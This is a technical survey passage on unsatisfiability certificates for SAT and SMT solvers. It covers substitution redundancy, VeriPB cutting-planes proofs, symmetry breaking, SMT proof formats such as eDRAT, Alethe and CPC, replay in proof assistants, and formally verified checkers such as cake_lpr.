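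Substitution redundancy (SR), which Buss and Thapen introduced, also lets the witness replace a variable with another literal. A witness can then swap two variables, or two whole pigeons. Buss and Thapen use such swaps to refute the pigeonhole formulas without any new variables. For three pigeons and two holes, the certificate runs as follows:

1. Add (¬p₂₁ ∨ p₁₁), with a witness that swaps pigeons 1 and 2. An assignment that violates this clause has pigeon 2 in hole 1 and pigeon 1 elsewhere. The formula treats all pigeons alike, so the swap keeps it satisfied and puts pigeon 1 in hole 1.
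2. Add ¬p₂₁, which is RUP. If pigeon 2 were in hole 1, the clause from step 1 would put pigeon 1 there too.
3. Delete the clause from step 1, and derive ¬p₃₁ in the same way by swapping pigeons 1 and 3.
4. Add the empty clause. Pigeons 2 and 3 must now both be in hole 2.

With n holes, n swaps reserve the first hole for pigeon 1 and leave n pigeons for the other n − 1 holes. The whole refutation takes about n²/2 swaps. Mathematicians would write "without loss of generality, pigeon 1 is in hole 1", and the witness justifies that assumption.

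PR also has polynomial-size refutations of the pigeonhole formulas without new variables. Avoiding new variables matters for solvers because, as Buss and Thapen note, nobody has a broadly applicable method for choosing useful ones. Satisfaction-driven clause learning has found PR proofs of the pigeonhole formulas automatically. It was much faster than CDCL, but its running time still seemed to grow exponentially, so short proofs can be hard to find.

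Deletion can also shorten certificates. Buss and Thapen studied a variant of the pigeonhole formulas that encodes each pigeon's hole number in binary. They proved that RAT certificates for this variant must be exponentially long if they use neither deletions nor new variables. Polynomial length is enough if the certificate may delete clauses that would make later lines fail the RAT test.

Once certificates may introduce new variables, most of these differences in power disappear. DRAT, PR with deletion, SR with deletion and extended resolution are then all equivalent, in the sense that a polynomial-time program can translate a proof in one system into a proof in any other. One direction is easy, since RAT already permits definitions. For the other, Buss and Thapen show how extended resolution can imitate an SR step. For each variable x, it introduces a new variable x′ and defines it by

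x′ ↔ (x ∧ C) ∨ (τ(x) ∧ ¬C)

The new variables keep the old values if C is true and take the repaired values if C is false. Resolution can then derive the formula and C, both written in the new variables, and the proof continues with those variables.

According to *The strength of the dominance rule* (Kołodziejczyk and Thapen, 2024), extended resolution is so strong that proving lower bounds for it seems well beyond current methods. So although DRAT probably has hard formulas, no counterpart to Haken's theorem identifies them.

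A polynomial increase in length can still be too large in practice. The imitation above copies every variable at each step, which would make a certificate with millions of steps impractically long. Solvers that use parity reasoning have a milder version of this problem. A parity constraint requires an odd (or even) number of some variables to be true, and expressing it over k variables takes 2ᵏ⁻¹ clauses. The solver adds two such constraints in a single step, like equations, but a DRAT certificate must derive the result clause by clause. *Certifying Parity Reasoning Efficiently Using Pseudo-Boolean Proofs* (2022) calls the overhead of earlier DRAT methods for this prohibitive.

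### Proofs by adding inequalities

VeriPB is a proof format and checker for linear inequalities whose variables are 0 (false) or 1 (true). The negation of x is 1 − x, and a clause becomes the inequality requiring its literals to add up to at least 1. The underlying proof system, cutting planes, can multiply inequalities by positive whole numbers and add them together. It can also divide an inequality by a positive whole number that divides every coefficient, then round the constant, which is valid because the variables take only whole values.

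The three pigeons and two holes show how this works. The pigeon clauses become

p₁₁ + p₁₂ ≥ 1, p₂₁ + p₂₂ ≥ 1, p₃₁ + p₃₂ ≥ 1,

and adding them gives

p₁₁ + p₁₂ + p₂₁ + p₂₂ + p₃₁ + p₃₂ ≥ 3.

For hole 1, the clause (¬p₁₁ ∨ ¬p₂₁) becomes (1 − p₁₁) + (1 − p₂₁) ≥ 1, which simplifies to p₁₁ + p₂₁ ≤ 1. The other two clauses give p₁₁ + p₃₁ ≤ 1 and p₂₁ + p₃₁ ≤ 1. Each variable appears twice among the three inequalities, so their sum is

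2p₁₁ + 2p₂₁ + 2p₃₁ ≤ 3.

Dividing by 2 gives a bound of 1½, and since a sum of whole numbers can't lie between 1 and 2, the bound rounds down:

p₁₁ + p₂₁ + p₃₁ ≤ 1.

Hole 2 likewise gives p₁₂ + p₂₂ + p₃₂ ≤ 1. Adding the two hole inequalities shows that all six variables sum to at most 2. They also sum to at least 3, so the formula is unsatisfiable.

Without rounding there would be no contradiction, because setting every variable to ½ satisfies all nine inequalities. With more pigeons, the proof derives the "at most one" inequality for each hole by introducing one pigeon at a time and rounding after each. It uses every clause once, so the number of additions is roughly the number of clauses. Resolution has no way to count in comparably few steps.

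*Faster Certified Symmetry Breaking Using Orders With Auxiliary Variables* (2025) explains that every inequality in a VeriPB file has a number, and that a cutting-planes step is a line that starts with `pol` and ends with a semicolon. If the three clauses for hole 1 have numbers 4, 5 and 6, the line `pol 4 5 + 6 + 2 d ;` adds them and divides by 2. Like an LRAT hint, the line lists the inequalities to use, so the checker doesn't have to search for them.

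VeriPB can also introduce new variables, which lets it handle parity. For example, the equation x + y + z = 2w + 1, with w a new 0-1 variable, means that an odd number of x, y and z are true. Two parity constraints can then be added as ordinary equations.

### Symmetry breaking as a proof step

A symmetry of a formula is a renaming of its literals that leaves the formula unchanged, such as swapping two pigeons. Solvers can use symmetries to avoid searching many equivalent cases. A common method fixes an order on the variables and treats each assignment as a binary number. For each chosen symmetry, it adds a lex-leader constraint, which requires the assignment to be no larger than its image under that symmetry.

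Kołodziejczyk and Thapen explain why this is safe. If the formula is satisfiable, it has a smallest satisfying assignment. The image of that assignment under a symmetry also satisfies the formula, so it can't be smaller. The smallest assignment therefore meets the new constraint. It also meets the constraints for all the other symmetries, so the solver can add several at once.

This argument is hard to express in an SR certificate when there are several symmetries. SR requires the repaired assignment to satisfy the current formula, including the lex-leader constraints already added. Applying the second symmetry may break the first constraint, applying the first symmetry again may break the second, and so on. The process ends because each repair makes the assignment smaller, but the certificate would have to describe the final assignment.

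VeriPB's dominance rule, from *Certified Symmetry and Dominance Breaking for Combinatorial Optimisation* (2022), requires less of each repair. When an assignment violates the new constraint, the repaired assignment must be strictly smaller and satisfy a core set of constraints, which can be the original formula, but it may violate constraints that the proof has added since. Because there are only finitely many assignments, repeated repairs must eventually end. The certificate therefore only has to prove that a single repair works, without carrying out the whole sequence. The same rule can certify reasoning in constraint programming and in a solver that looks for the largest clique in a graph.

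It is not known whether DRAT needs such a rule. Kołodziejczyk and Thapen proved that extended resolution, and therefore DRAT, can handle a lex-leader constraint for any single symmetry with at most polynomial growth in proof length. How well it can handle several is open. They also showed that a version of VeriPB's system restricted to essentially the lexicographic order is equivalent to G₁, a proof system that allows limited reasoning with "for all" and "there exists" over true and false values. G₁ is one level above extended resolution in a hierarchy where theorists expect each level to be strictly stronger than the one below, but have not proved it. So VeriPB is plausibly stronger than DRAT, but DRAT might still be able to match it with polynomially longer certificates.

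### What richer rules cost

Each of these rules lets solvers certify more techniques, but makes the checker larger. A RUP checker needs little more than unit propagation. A PR or SR checker must also read witnesses and compare two simplified versions of the formula. The file must include the witness, because the checker would otherwise have to search for one. VeriPB's checker needs exact arithmetic on coefficients that can grow very large, and for the dominance rule it must also track the order and which constraints belong to the core. More code leaves more room for a bug that makes the checker accept an invalid certificate. Checkers with machine-checked correctness proofs, such as cake_lpr for PR and CakePB for VeriPB's inequalities, reduce this risk.

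Another option is to translate PR certificates into DRAT ones, which a method cited by Buss and Thapen does with a single extra variable. A solver can then use the richer PR rule while the user keeps the simpler DRAT checker. The translated certificate is longer, but the user doesn't have to trust the translator any more than the solver.

### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

In October 2026, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic found algorithms that refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Impagliazzo and Paturi had proposed in 1999 that for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT, the satisfiability problem for clauses of at most three literals, needs time 2^(cn) on formulas with n variables. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm, apart from a polynomial factor, as

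2^O(n log log n / √(log n)).

According to Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core of the paper's algorithm with no human input. The exponent in the algorithm's running time grows more slowly than any constant multiple of n. Both companies formalized their results in the proof assistant Lean.

The lower bounds for resolution still hold, because they never depended on the hypothesis. Some 3-CNF formulas with n variables need resolution proofs of at least 2^(cn) steps for some constant c > 0. Random formulas with enough clauses per variable are the standard example, and *Random 3-CNF formulas are hard for k-DNF resolution up to k = O(√log n)* (Carenini, 2026) proves exponential lower bounds on them even for a system stronger than resolution. On large enough formulas of this kind, the new algorithm takes fewer steps than the shortest resolution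 proof. Its runs therefore can't all be translated into resolution proofs or RUP certificates whose length is polynomial in the length of the run.

Haken's theorem would not be enough for this conclusion. A pigeonhole formula with N variables has only about √N holes, so the theorem's lower bound on proof length is about 2^(δ√N), which is smaller than the running time of the new algorithm.

The resolution bounds don't apply to the algorithm because it counts satisfying assignments instead of deriving clauses. A count of zero means that the formula is unsatisfiable. *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026) describes one version. It builds a polynomial whose value at 0 is the count, evaluates it at points where the formula splits into nearly independent parts, and uses those values to reconstruct the value at 0. A record of the run would be a certificate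 in Cook and Reckhow's sense, since a checker could replay it. The lower bounds for resolution don't apply to DRAT either, so DRAT might be able to express such runs at comparable length, but this would need to be proved.

The result leaves open whether NP equals coNP, since the running time is still far from polynomial. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, point out that it is also consistent with a 1990 conjecture that no algorithm can bring the exponent down to n^(1−ε) for any constant ε > 0. The result does not speed up any actual solver either. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the faster version of OpenAI's algorithm is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses.

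## Certificates for SMT solvers

The assertions a = b, p(a) and ¬p(b) contradict each other for any predicate p. But a SAT solver treats a = b, p(a) and p(b) as unrelated variables, and making the first two true and the last one false satisfies all three assertions, so no DRAT certificate can refute them. The contradiction depends on the fact that equal things have the same properties. A certificate from an SMT solver has to justify every such fact that the solver used, as well as the steps that turned the user's formula into clauses.

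### What an SMT certificate has to justify

Most SMT solvers follow a scheme called CDCL(T), where T stands for a theory such as arithmetic. The solver replaces each basic statement, such as a = b or x < 0, with a propositional variable and lets a SAT solver search for an assignment. A separate procedure for each theory tests whether the chosen truth values are possible together. If they are not, the procedure returns a theory lemma, a clause that always holds in the theory and rules out that combination. In the example, the lemma is

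¬(a = b) ∨ ¬p(a) ∨ p(b).

The SAT solver adds the lemma and carries on. Here, unit propagation then reaches a conflict at once.

Realistic queries mix several kinds of reasoning. Shah, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Sundance*, trace one from Verus, a tool that verifies Rust programs by sending questions to an SMT solver. It concerns a loop that goes through a list and keeps an upper bound on the elements so far. Verus must show that if the bound is right before the loop handles position i, it is still right afterwards. The solver assumes the opposite and looks for a contradiction:

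1. Some position up to and including i must hold an element above the new bound. The solver introduces a new constant j for that position, a step known as skolemization.
2. The old bound was right for every position before i. The solver applies this general statement to j, which gives a quantifier instance.
3. The SAT solver splits on whether j comes before i. If it does, the old bound covers its element, and the new bound is at least as large.
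4. If it doesn't, j must equal i, because no other whole number is at least i and less than i + 1.
5. Equal positions hold equal elements, and the new bound is at least as large as the element at i.

Only the case split is propositional, so a mistake in any other step could produce a false "unsatisfiable" answer that a DRAT checker would accept.

Solvers also rewrite the formula before the search starts. They simplify terms, eliminate variables and "if-then-else" expressions, and name subformulas when converting to CNF. If one of these steps changes the meaning, the rest of the certificate may be a valid refutation of a different formula from the one the user supplied.

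### A refutation with equality

Philipp extended z3, the solver that Verus calls, to write certificates with numbered steps and LRAT-style hints. For the formulas a = b, p(a) and ¬p(b), the certificate has eight steps. Below, N stands for the whole term "not p(b)", and E stands for the statement that p(a) and p(b) have the same truth value.

1. a = b (assertion)
2. p(a) (assertion)
3. N (assertion)
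4. ¬N ∨ ¬p(b) (meaning of "not")
5. ¬p(b) (RUP, hints 3 and 4)
6. ¬(a = b) ∨ E (congruence)
7. ¬E ∨ ¬p(a) ∨ p(b) (meaning of E)
8. the empty clause (RUP, hints 1, 2, 6, 7 and 5)

The last step works like any LRAT step. Steps 1 and 2 make a = b and p(a) true. Step 6 then forces E, step 7 forces p(b), and step 5 is then false. Steps 4 and 7 come from converting the formula to clauses, and the checker compares them with fixed templates for the logical connectives. Only step 6 depends on the theory. It uses congruence, the rule that applying the same function or predicate to equal arguments gives equal results, and the certificate lists a = b as the premise.

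Lemmas about equality often hide a longer chain. Shah and colleagues give the example

¬(e = u) ∨ ¬(e = g(f(a))) ∨ ¬(a = b) ∨ g(f(b)) = u.

To see that the lemma holds, suppose the three equalities it negates are true. From a = b, congruence gives f(a) = f(b) and then g(f(a)) = g(f(b)). So g(f(b)) = g(f(a)) = e = u. The lemma doesn't include f(a) = f(b), so either the certificate supplies this chain of equalities or the checker has to find it. The checker can do this fairly easily by grouping terms already shown to be equal, and merging two groups whenever they contain applications of the same function whose corresponding arguments are in the same group.

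### Farkas certificates

Lemmas about linear inequalities have an even more compact justification. Suppose the SAT solver has made these three statements true:

2x + y ≥ 7, x ≤ 2, y ≤ 2

The arithmetic procedure replies with the lemma that at least one of them is false. As evidence it gives a multiplier for each inequality, here 1, 2 and 1. The checker writes every inequality as "something ≥ 0", multiplies and adds:

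1·(2x + y − 7) + 2·(2 − x) + 1·(2 − y) ≥ 0

The variables cancel, which leaves −1 ≥ 0, so no x and y satisfy all three inequalities. The list of multipliers is a Farkas certificate. *Extending DRAT to SMT* (Hitarth, Codel and colleagues, 2024) states Farkas' lemma as follows: a set of linear inequalities has no solution in the real numbers exactly when some non-negative combination of them, together with the trivial inequality 1 > 0, gives −1 ≥ 0 or 0 > 0. Every set with no real solution therefore has a certificate. The solver solves a linear program to find the multipliers, but the checker only multiplies and adds fractions.

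Strict inequalities work the same way, with 0 > 0 as the usual contradiction. A statement such as x ≠ 0 splits into two cases, x > 0 and x < 0, and each needs its own multipliers.

Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025), in *PICID*, use Farkas certificates to check claims about neural networks. Their toy network has three inputs between 0 and 1 and computes

o = max(2i₂ + i₃, 0) − max(i₁ − i₂, 0).

The claim is that o can't be −2 or less. Each "max" has two cases, and the whole network is linear once a case is chosen for each. Since i₂ and i₃ are never negative, the first "max" is always 2i₂ + i₃. If i₁ − i₂ is also non-negative, then o = 3i₂ + i₃ − i₁, which rearranges to i₁ − 3i₂ − i₃ + o = 0. But if i₁ is at most 1, i₂ and i₃ are at least 0, and o is at most −2, the left side is at most −1, so it can't equal 0. The certificate for this case consists of the multipliers 1, 3, 1 and 1 for those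 four bounds, and the other case has a similar one.

Over the integers, multipliers alone aren't enough. No integer satisfies both 2x ≥ 1 and 2x ≤ 1, but no combination of the two inequalities gives a contradiction, because they have the real solution x = ½. In such cases the certificate also needs rounding steps, like those in VeriPB, or case splits.

### Why RAT steps fail with theories

RAT lets a SAT solver add a clause that excludes some satisfying assignments, as long as one survives. Hitarth and colleagues show how this goes wrong once variables stand for statements about numbers. Let p mean x < 0, q mean x ≥ 1 and r mean x ≥ 2, and take the formula

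(¬p ∨ q) ∧ (p ∨ r) ∧ (q ∨ ¬r).

The formula is satisfiable, for example with x = 2. The one-literal clause p is RAT because only (¬p ∨ q) contains ¬p, and the combined clause (p ∨ q) is RUP. Making p and q false forces r and falsifies the last clause. But adding p makes the formula unsatisfiable, because p and the first clause force q, and no number is both below 0 and at least 1.

The soundness argument for RAT relies on repairing an assignment by flipping the pivot. Here, flipping p to true leaves q and r true. The result is fine as a propositional assignment, but no value of x matches it. If the lemma (¬p ∨ ¬q) had already been in the formula, p would have failed the RAT test against it. But solvers generate lemmas only as needed during the search, so the lemma may be missing when the test is run.

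RUP stays sound because a RUP clause follows from the formula and so excludes none of its models. Hitarth and colleagues' checker therefore accepts only RUP for the propositional steps. Philipp's format also omits RAT. It introduces new symbols only through definition and skolemization steps, and its checker inspects the form of those steps.

### Adding lemmas to a DRAT file

The cheapest design keeps the SAT solver's certificate and adds the theory lemmas to it. Z3's *Topics in SMT*, a set of lecture slides, describes lemmas as trusted assumptions in a RUP proof, which leaves the question of who checks the assumptions. Hitarth and colleagues' format, eDRAT, marks each lemma with a t and each clause of the input with an a. If 1 stands for a = b, 2 for p(a) and 3 for p(b), the clauses of the earlier example look like this:

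```
a 1 0
a 2 0
a -3 0
t -1 -2 3 0
0
```

Earlier lines, omitted here, define the three numbers. A set of tools called Valido checks the file in two passes. It first gives the input clauses and the lemmas to DRAT-trim, as if they were one propositional formula, and DRAT-trim reports which lemmas the refutation needs. On average, the refutation needed about one in eight lemmas in real arithmetic and one in two in the theory of equality.

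Valido then justifies the needed lemmas. For each one, an untrusted Rust program computes a Farkas certificate or a list of congruence steps, and a small checker confirms it. Hitarth and colleagues wrote these checkers in Lean and proved them sound. The propositional pass still relies on DRAT-trim, which has no soundness proof, although a verified LRAT checker could repeat that pass.

In tests with cvc5, the solver wrote an eDRAT certificate for all 4,992 problems it found unsatisfiable in the two theories, and Hitarth and colleagues report that all the proofs were valid. But the certificates start from the clauses, so they don't cover preprocessing or the conversion to CNF. Part of the format's advantage comes from this omission. On problems about equality, cvc5 uses a symmetry-breaking technique that it must switch off to write more detailed certificates. With eDRAT it can leave the technique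 on, but then nobody checks that step. Hitarth and colleagues suggest closing the gap with separate certificates for preprocessing, a tool that compares the formula before and after each conversion, or a preprocessor with its own correctness proof.

Shah and colleagues narrowed it by building a solver, Sundance, that does very little preprocessing. They also extended eDRAT with lines for skolemization and quantifier instances. They evaluated Sundance on queries from Verus and two other program verifiers, checking the certificate for every "unsatisfiable" answer, and all passed except one that ran out of time. But their version of Valido can hand a lemma to another SMT solver, which the user must then trust for it. The conversion to clauses also remains unchecked, and Philipp found a case in which Sundance correctly refuted a different problem from the one in its input.

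In *Theory-Specific Proof Steps Witnessing Correctness* (2021), Otoni, Blicha and colleagues made the solver OpenSMT write its own justification for each lemma, and also covered the conversion to clauses. Hitarth and colleagues doubt that this conversion check would handle all of cvc5's rewriting. In *DRAT Proofs of Unsatisfiability for SAT Modulo Monotonic Theories* (2024), Feng and colleagues avoided separate theory checkers by deriving the lemmas in DRAT. This works for theories in which making more variables true never makes a true statement false. For example, adding roads to a map never cuts off a town.

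### Alethe and cvc5's own format

More detailed formats record each inference, including those made in preprocessing, as an application of a named rule. Alethe began as the format of one solver, veriT. In *Alethe* (2021), Schurr, Fleury and colleagues proposed it for general use. Each step of an Alethe proof gives its rule, the earlier steps it uses and the clause it derives. For example, one rule takes "if A then B else C" and derives A ∨ C. *Improving the SMT Proof Reconstruction Pipeline in Isabelle/HOL*, by Lachnitt, Fleury and colleagues, reports that Alethe has 103 rules. They cover linear arithmetic over integers and reals, functions and predicates such as p above, and quantifiers.

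The usual checker for Alethe is Carcara, a Rust program with no correctness proof. It can check every step except holes, which are steps that state a conclusion without enough justification to check it efficiently. Alethe has two rules for holes. Solvers use `hole` when no other rule fits, and `lia_generic` to introduce any valid lemma about linear inequalities over the integers without justification. Checking such a lemma may take more than polynomial time. Carcara can fill in most of veriT's `lia_generic` steps by using cvc5 to produce a detailed proof of each one. Carcara then checks these proofs, so cvc5 doesn't have to be trusted.

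Isac and colleagues' neural-network verifier also writes Alethe certificates, and Carcara accepted more than 99% of them. The certificates don't cover the verifier's preprocessing of the network.

cvc5's own format, the Cooperating Proof Calculus (CPC), follows the solver's internal reasoning much more closely and has more than 660 rules, some of them for strings and higher-order logic. The close match has a drawback that cvc5's *Proof format* page points out: CPC inherits the solver's own treatment of some operators, which differs from SMT-LIB, the standard input language. For example, cvc5 mixes integers and reals freely inside a term.

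The standard checker for CPC is Ethos, an unverified C++ program. It reads the proof rules from a file of definitions in a language called Eunoia, so a wrong definition could make Ethos accept a bad step. An older format, LFSC, has the same weakness. Some of its rules include small programs that the checker runs, and *Extending SMTCoq, a Certified Checker for SMT (Extended Abstract)* (2016) notes that the validity of a certificate depends on those programs being correct. Shah and colleagues also list a newer CPC checker, Logos, written in Lean.

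### Replay inside a proof assistant

Proof assistants let users check these detailed certificates without trusting the checker's code. *LEAN-SMT* (Mohamed, Mascarenhas and colleagues, 2025) translates each step of a CPC certificate into a Lean proof, which Lean's kernel then checks. If the translation has a bug, the kernel rejects the proof.

The translation has to handle each rule separately. For 163 rules, Mohamed and colleagues proved a Lean theorem that matches the rule directly. Another 37 need a tactic, a small program that assembles a proof from several theorems. One of these tactics handles the addition of inequalities, as in a Farkas certificate. It picks among nine theorems, depending on whether each inequality uses <, ≤ or =, and converts integers to reals where the two mix. For five more rules, which involve heavier computation such as showing that two polynomials are equal, Lean-SMT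 runs programs that have been proved correct in Lean. These 205 rules are about 30% of those in CPC, and Lean-SMT leaves steps that use any other rule for the user to prove.

Isabelle has for years replayed certificates from z3 and veriT in a similar way. Lachnitt and colleagues added support for cvc5 by making it output certificates in the Alethe format. They had expected to reuse Isabelle's existing Alethe code unchanged, but found that it lacked some Alethe rules and in places relied on details of veriT's output that the format doesn't require.

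SMTCoq's developers instead wrote a checker in Coq, now called Rocq, and proved once that it accepts only valid certificates. Running the checker is faster than building a new proof for every step, but any change to the certificate format requires a new correctness proof. Mohamed and colleagues note that SMTCoq works only with versions of veriT up to 2016. Users who run the checker as a standalone OCaml program must also trust the mechanism that extracts the program from Coq.

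Mohamed and colleagues compared Lean-SMT, Ethos and SMTCoq on 24,817 unsatisfiable problems from the 2024 SMT competition. They chose only problems in the theories Lean-SMT supports, which are mainly linear arithmetic and uninterpreted functions, and gave each run 20 minutes for solving and checking. SMTCoq doesn't support quantifiers, so the quantifier-free problems allow a fairer comparison.

| Problems | Solver and checker | Certificates produced | Accepted | Accepted, no holes |
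|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 24,817 | cvc5 and Ethos | 21,541 | 21,196 | 18,018 |
| All 24,817 | cvc5 and Lean-SMT | 21,595 | 15,271 | 14,099 |
| All 24,817 | veriT and SMTCoq | 4,178 | 4,178 | 4,178 |
| 11,804 quantifier-free | cvc5 and Ethos | 9,203 | 8,860 | 6,892 |
| 11,804 quantifier-free | cvc5 and Lean-SMT | 9,263 | 5,091 | 4,869 |
| 11,804 quantifier-free | veriT and SMTCoq | 4,178 | 4,178 | 4,178 |

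Ethos accepted 98% of cvc5's certificates and Lean-SMT accepted 71%. These figures include certificates with holes, where the checker verified all steps except the holes. Without them, the shares fall to 84% and 65%. An accepted certificate with a hole is a much weaker result than an accepted LRAT file, because the whole refutation may depend on the unverified step. SMTCoq accepted every certificate it received, so its total is low because the old version of veriT could supply so few.

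Mohamed and colleagues also tried 5,000 problems that Isabelle had generated from its own libraries. These problems are much closer to the goals that a proof assistant's users would send to a solver. cvc5 produced certificates for 2,868 of them, and Lean-SMT accepted 2,847 of those certificates with no holes.

### Bit-blasting

For some theories, the solver can avoid theory lemmas. One is the theory of bit-vectors, which represent the fixed-width values that processors compute with. Many solvers translate bit-vector formulas into SAT by making each bit a propositional variable and each operation a circuit written as clauses. *DRAT-based Bit-Vector Proofs in CVC4* (Ozdemir, Niemetz and colleagues, 2019) calls this translation bit-blasting.

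Suppose a formula says that y = x + 1 and y = x, where x and y have four bits each. Adding 1 always flips the lowest bit, so the lowest bits x₀ and y₀ must differ:

(x₀ ∨ y₀) ∧ (¬x₀ ∨ ¬y₀)

The second equation makes them equal:

(¬x₀ ∨ y₀) ∧ (x₀ ∨ ¬y₀)

These are the four clauses of the introductory example, and the same two-line LRAT certificate refutes them. After a complete translation, the formula no longer involves a theory, so even RAT steps are sound again.

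The translation still needs a justification. Ozdemir and colleagues built DRAT certificates into the larger proofs that CVC4, the predecessor of cvc5, wrote for its bit-vector answers. Lean's `bv_decide` tactic instead uses a bit-blaster that its developers have proved correct, so individual translations need no certificates. A SAT solver refutes the clauses and writes an LRAT certificate, which a verified checker validates. Lean runs part of this check as compiled code for speed, so the result depends on Lean's compiler as well as its kernel, as Philipp points out.

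Philipp built a similar chain in Isabelle, where a single theorem covers everything from the parsed formula to the LRAT check. The chain also handles floating-point numbers, but only with the default rounding mode. Several bit patterns represent "not a number", the result of operations such as 0/0, and Philipp found that a translation that always used the same one would be unsound. On a test set of 81 bit-vector queries from Verus, the chain certified 80, and the remaining one was satisfiable.

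Bit-blasting works only on values with a fixed number of bits, so it can't replace theory lemmas for unbounded integers, real numbers or quantifiers over infinite sets.

### Certificates from an extended z3

For formulas outside the theory of bit-vectors, Philipp's z3 certificates combine LRAT-style hints with a justification for each theory step. For example, the certificate that a = b, p(a) and ¬p(b) contradict each other used congruence and two of the 16 templates for logical connectives. Other rules cover Farkas multipliers, integer rounding, quantifier instances and facts about data types. For preprocessing, there is a rewriting rule under which the checker converts both sides of a claimed equality to a standard polynomial form and compares them.

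A hole in this format always fails the check. The checker traces back from the empty clause through the hints and returns "certified" only if every step it reaches passes and every assumption it reaches is an assertion in the input. Holes it doesn't reach don't affect the verdict. Comparing the assumptions with the input keeps the checker from certifying a valid refutation of the wrong problem, provided that its parser reads the input correctly. The parser is not verified, but Philipp tested it against a separately written one.

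AI agents wrote two checkers for the format, each with a machine-checked soundness proof. One comes from an Isabelle theory, and the other is a faster Rust program verified with Verus. To know what "certified" means, a reader must trust 489 lines of Isabelle definitions.

Philipp reports that all 3,726 queries in the evaluation passed. Both checkers accepted 3,710, and the bit-blasting chain certified the other 16. But 3,533 came from verifying Philipp's own certificate checkers with Verus. The remaining 193 came from 17 small example programs, nine from an earlier tutorial by Philipp and eight that an AI agent wrote to survey Verus's features before the format existed. Philipp says the result shows that the format covers the code it was built for, and doesn't estimate coverage of other Verus programs.

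A separate run on Verus's standard library is probably a better guide. It certified 95.9% of the library's proof obligations and left 87 uncertified, mostly about real numbers and nonlinear arithmetic. The parsers accept only the part of SMT-LIB that Verus uses, so the 3,726 queries aren't comparable to the competition problems that Mohamed and colleagues used. The format also doesn't cover strings, or arrays as a separate theory.

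### Why SMT has no single format

In SAT solving, one simple test, RUP, can check nearly every step a solver takes, and RAT can check most of the rest. Neither test depends on how the solver found a clause. For SMT, Hitarth and colleagues observe that checking a theory lemma given without a proof amounts to solving a small SMT problem. A common SMT proof format must therefore either include rules for every theory or leave hard work to the checker.

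Proof rules tend to reflect the solver they came from. Lachnitt and colleagues found that CPC has a rule for deriving B from A and "A implies B", while Alethe needs several steps because it mostly works with clauses. In many such cases they wrote a special translation, and where that didn't suit, they added new rules to Alethe. They also had to correct errors and ambiguities in Alethe's specification.

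Solver developers also disagree about how much detail a proof should include. Small steps are easy to check, but writing them slows the solver down and can force it to turn off useful techniques. Larger steps add little overhead but can be hard to replay, as Isabelle users found with z3's older proofs.

SMT solving has faced less outside pressure to settle these differences than SAT solving. SMT-LIB standardizes the input language but not the proofs. The SMT competition introduced an exhibition track for proofs in 2022, and *Unsatisfiability Proofs in the Yices 2 SMT Solver* (Bertalanic, 2025) reports that only three solvers took part in 2023. According to Shah and colleagues, program verifiers, which are among the heaviest users of SMT solvers, don't check the solvers' proofs.

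## Checkers that are themselves proved correct

A checker should reject the certificate when a solver makes a mistake, but a faulty checker may accept an invalid certificate, and no later step would catch the error. Tan, Heule and Myreen (2021), in *cake_lpr*, argue that a checker is easier to trust than a solver because it is small enough for people to audit and because developers can prove its algorithm correct in a proof assistant. Small size alone has not been enough to prevent errors, since Philipp found that three unverified checkers, including DRAT-trim, accept certificates of unsatisfiability for some satisfiable formulas.

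### What the theorem covers

In 2017 Cruz-Filipe and colleagues presented two verified LRAT checkers, one written in ACL2 and one in Coq. The Coq checker is a function called `refute`, and its main theorem is

∀ c O, refute c O = true → unsat c,

where c is the formula and O is the certificate. If the function returns "true" for a formula together with any certificate at all, then no assignment satisfies the formula. O doesn't appear in the conclusion, so the user needn't trust the solver that wrote the certificate or any program that converted or trimmed it.

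The proof uses the arguments for RUP and RAT given earlier, but a proof assistant also requires the cases that are easy to miss on paper. *Fast and Verified UNSAT Certificate Checking* (Lammich, 2024) gives an example from the checker lrat_isa. If a clause contains both x and ¬x, assuming that all its literals are false gives contradictory assumptions, and the usual argument about unit propagation fails. Looking for such clauses would take time, so lrat_isa continues with the contradictory assumptions. A separate case in the proof shows that accepting the clause is harmless, because it is always true.

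For speed, lrat_isa stores literals as 32-bit integers and clause numbers as 64-bit integers, so Lammich also had to prove that no counter overflows. The proof relies on the formula's file having a bounded size and on the checker rejecting a certificate if it would have to read more than a set number of literals from it.

### From a function to a program

The Coq theorem is about a function in Coq's own language, but the user runs machine code. Tan and colleagues list three steps in between, each of which could introduce a bug:

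1. A code generator turns the function into source code in an ordinary programming language.
2. Programmers add code that parses the input, reads files and handles the command line.
3. A compiler translates all of this into machine code.

If the parser dropped a minus sign from the formula, the checker might correctly refute a different formula from the one the user asked about. Misreading the certificate is less serious, because it can only make the check fail or, by luck, produce another valid certificate.

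cake_lpr closes all three gaps. It checks LRAT certificates and also LPR ones, which add hints to the PR rule in the same way that LRAT adds them to RAT. Its developers used the proof assistant HOL4 and CakeML, a programming language whose syntax and meaning are defined inside HOL4. The proof has four layers:

1. At the top are the PR rules, stated for abstract sets of clauses. Tan and colleagues proved that a valid PR proof implies that the formula is unsatisfiable.
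2. Below them is a checking function that works on lists of integers. If it answers "yes", a valid PR proof exists.
3. The third layer is a CakeML program that does the same job with arrays and file access. A tool generated much of the code from HOL4 functions, along with proofs that the code matches them. The developers wrote the parts that most affect speed by hand and verified them separately.
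4. Finally, CakeML's compiler translates the program into machine code for x64 processors. The compiler has its own proof that the machine code behaves as the source program does.

Together, these proofs give a theorem about the machine code. It assumes that the processor, file system and command line behave as modelled in HOL4, and that the code is correctly loaded into memory. Under these assumptions, the program always ends without crashing, though it may run out of memory, and it affects the file system only by writing text to standard output and standard error. If the text on standard output is "s VERIFIED UNSAT", the first file named on the command line exists and parses to an unsatisfiable formula.

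No other output allows a conclusion about the formula. When the check fails, cake_lpr writes an error message to standard error but still ends normally, so a script that calls it should look for the exact line and not rely on the exit status.

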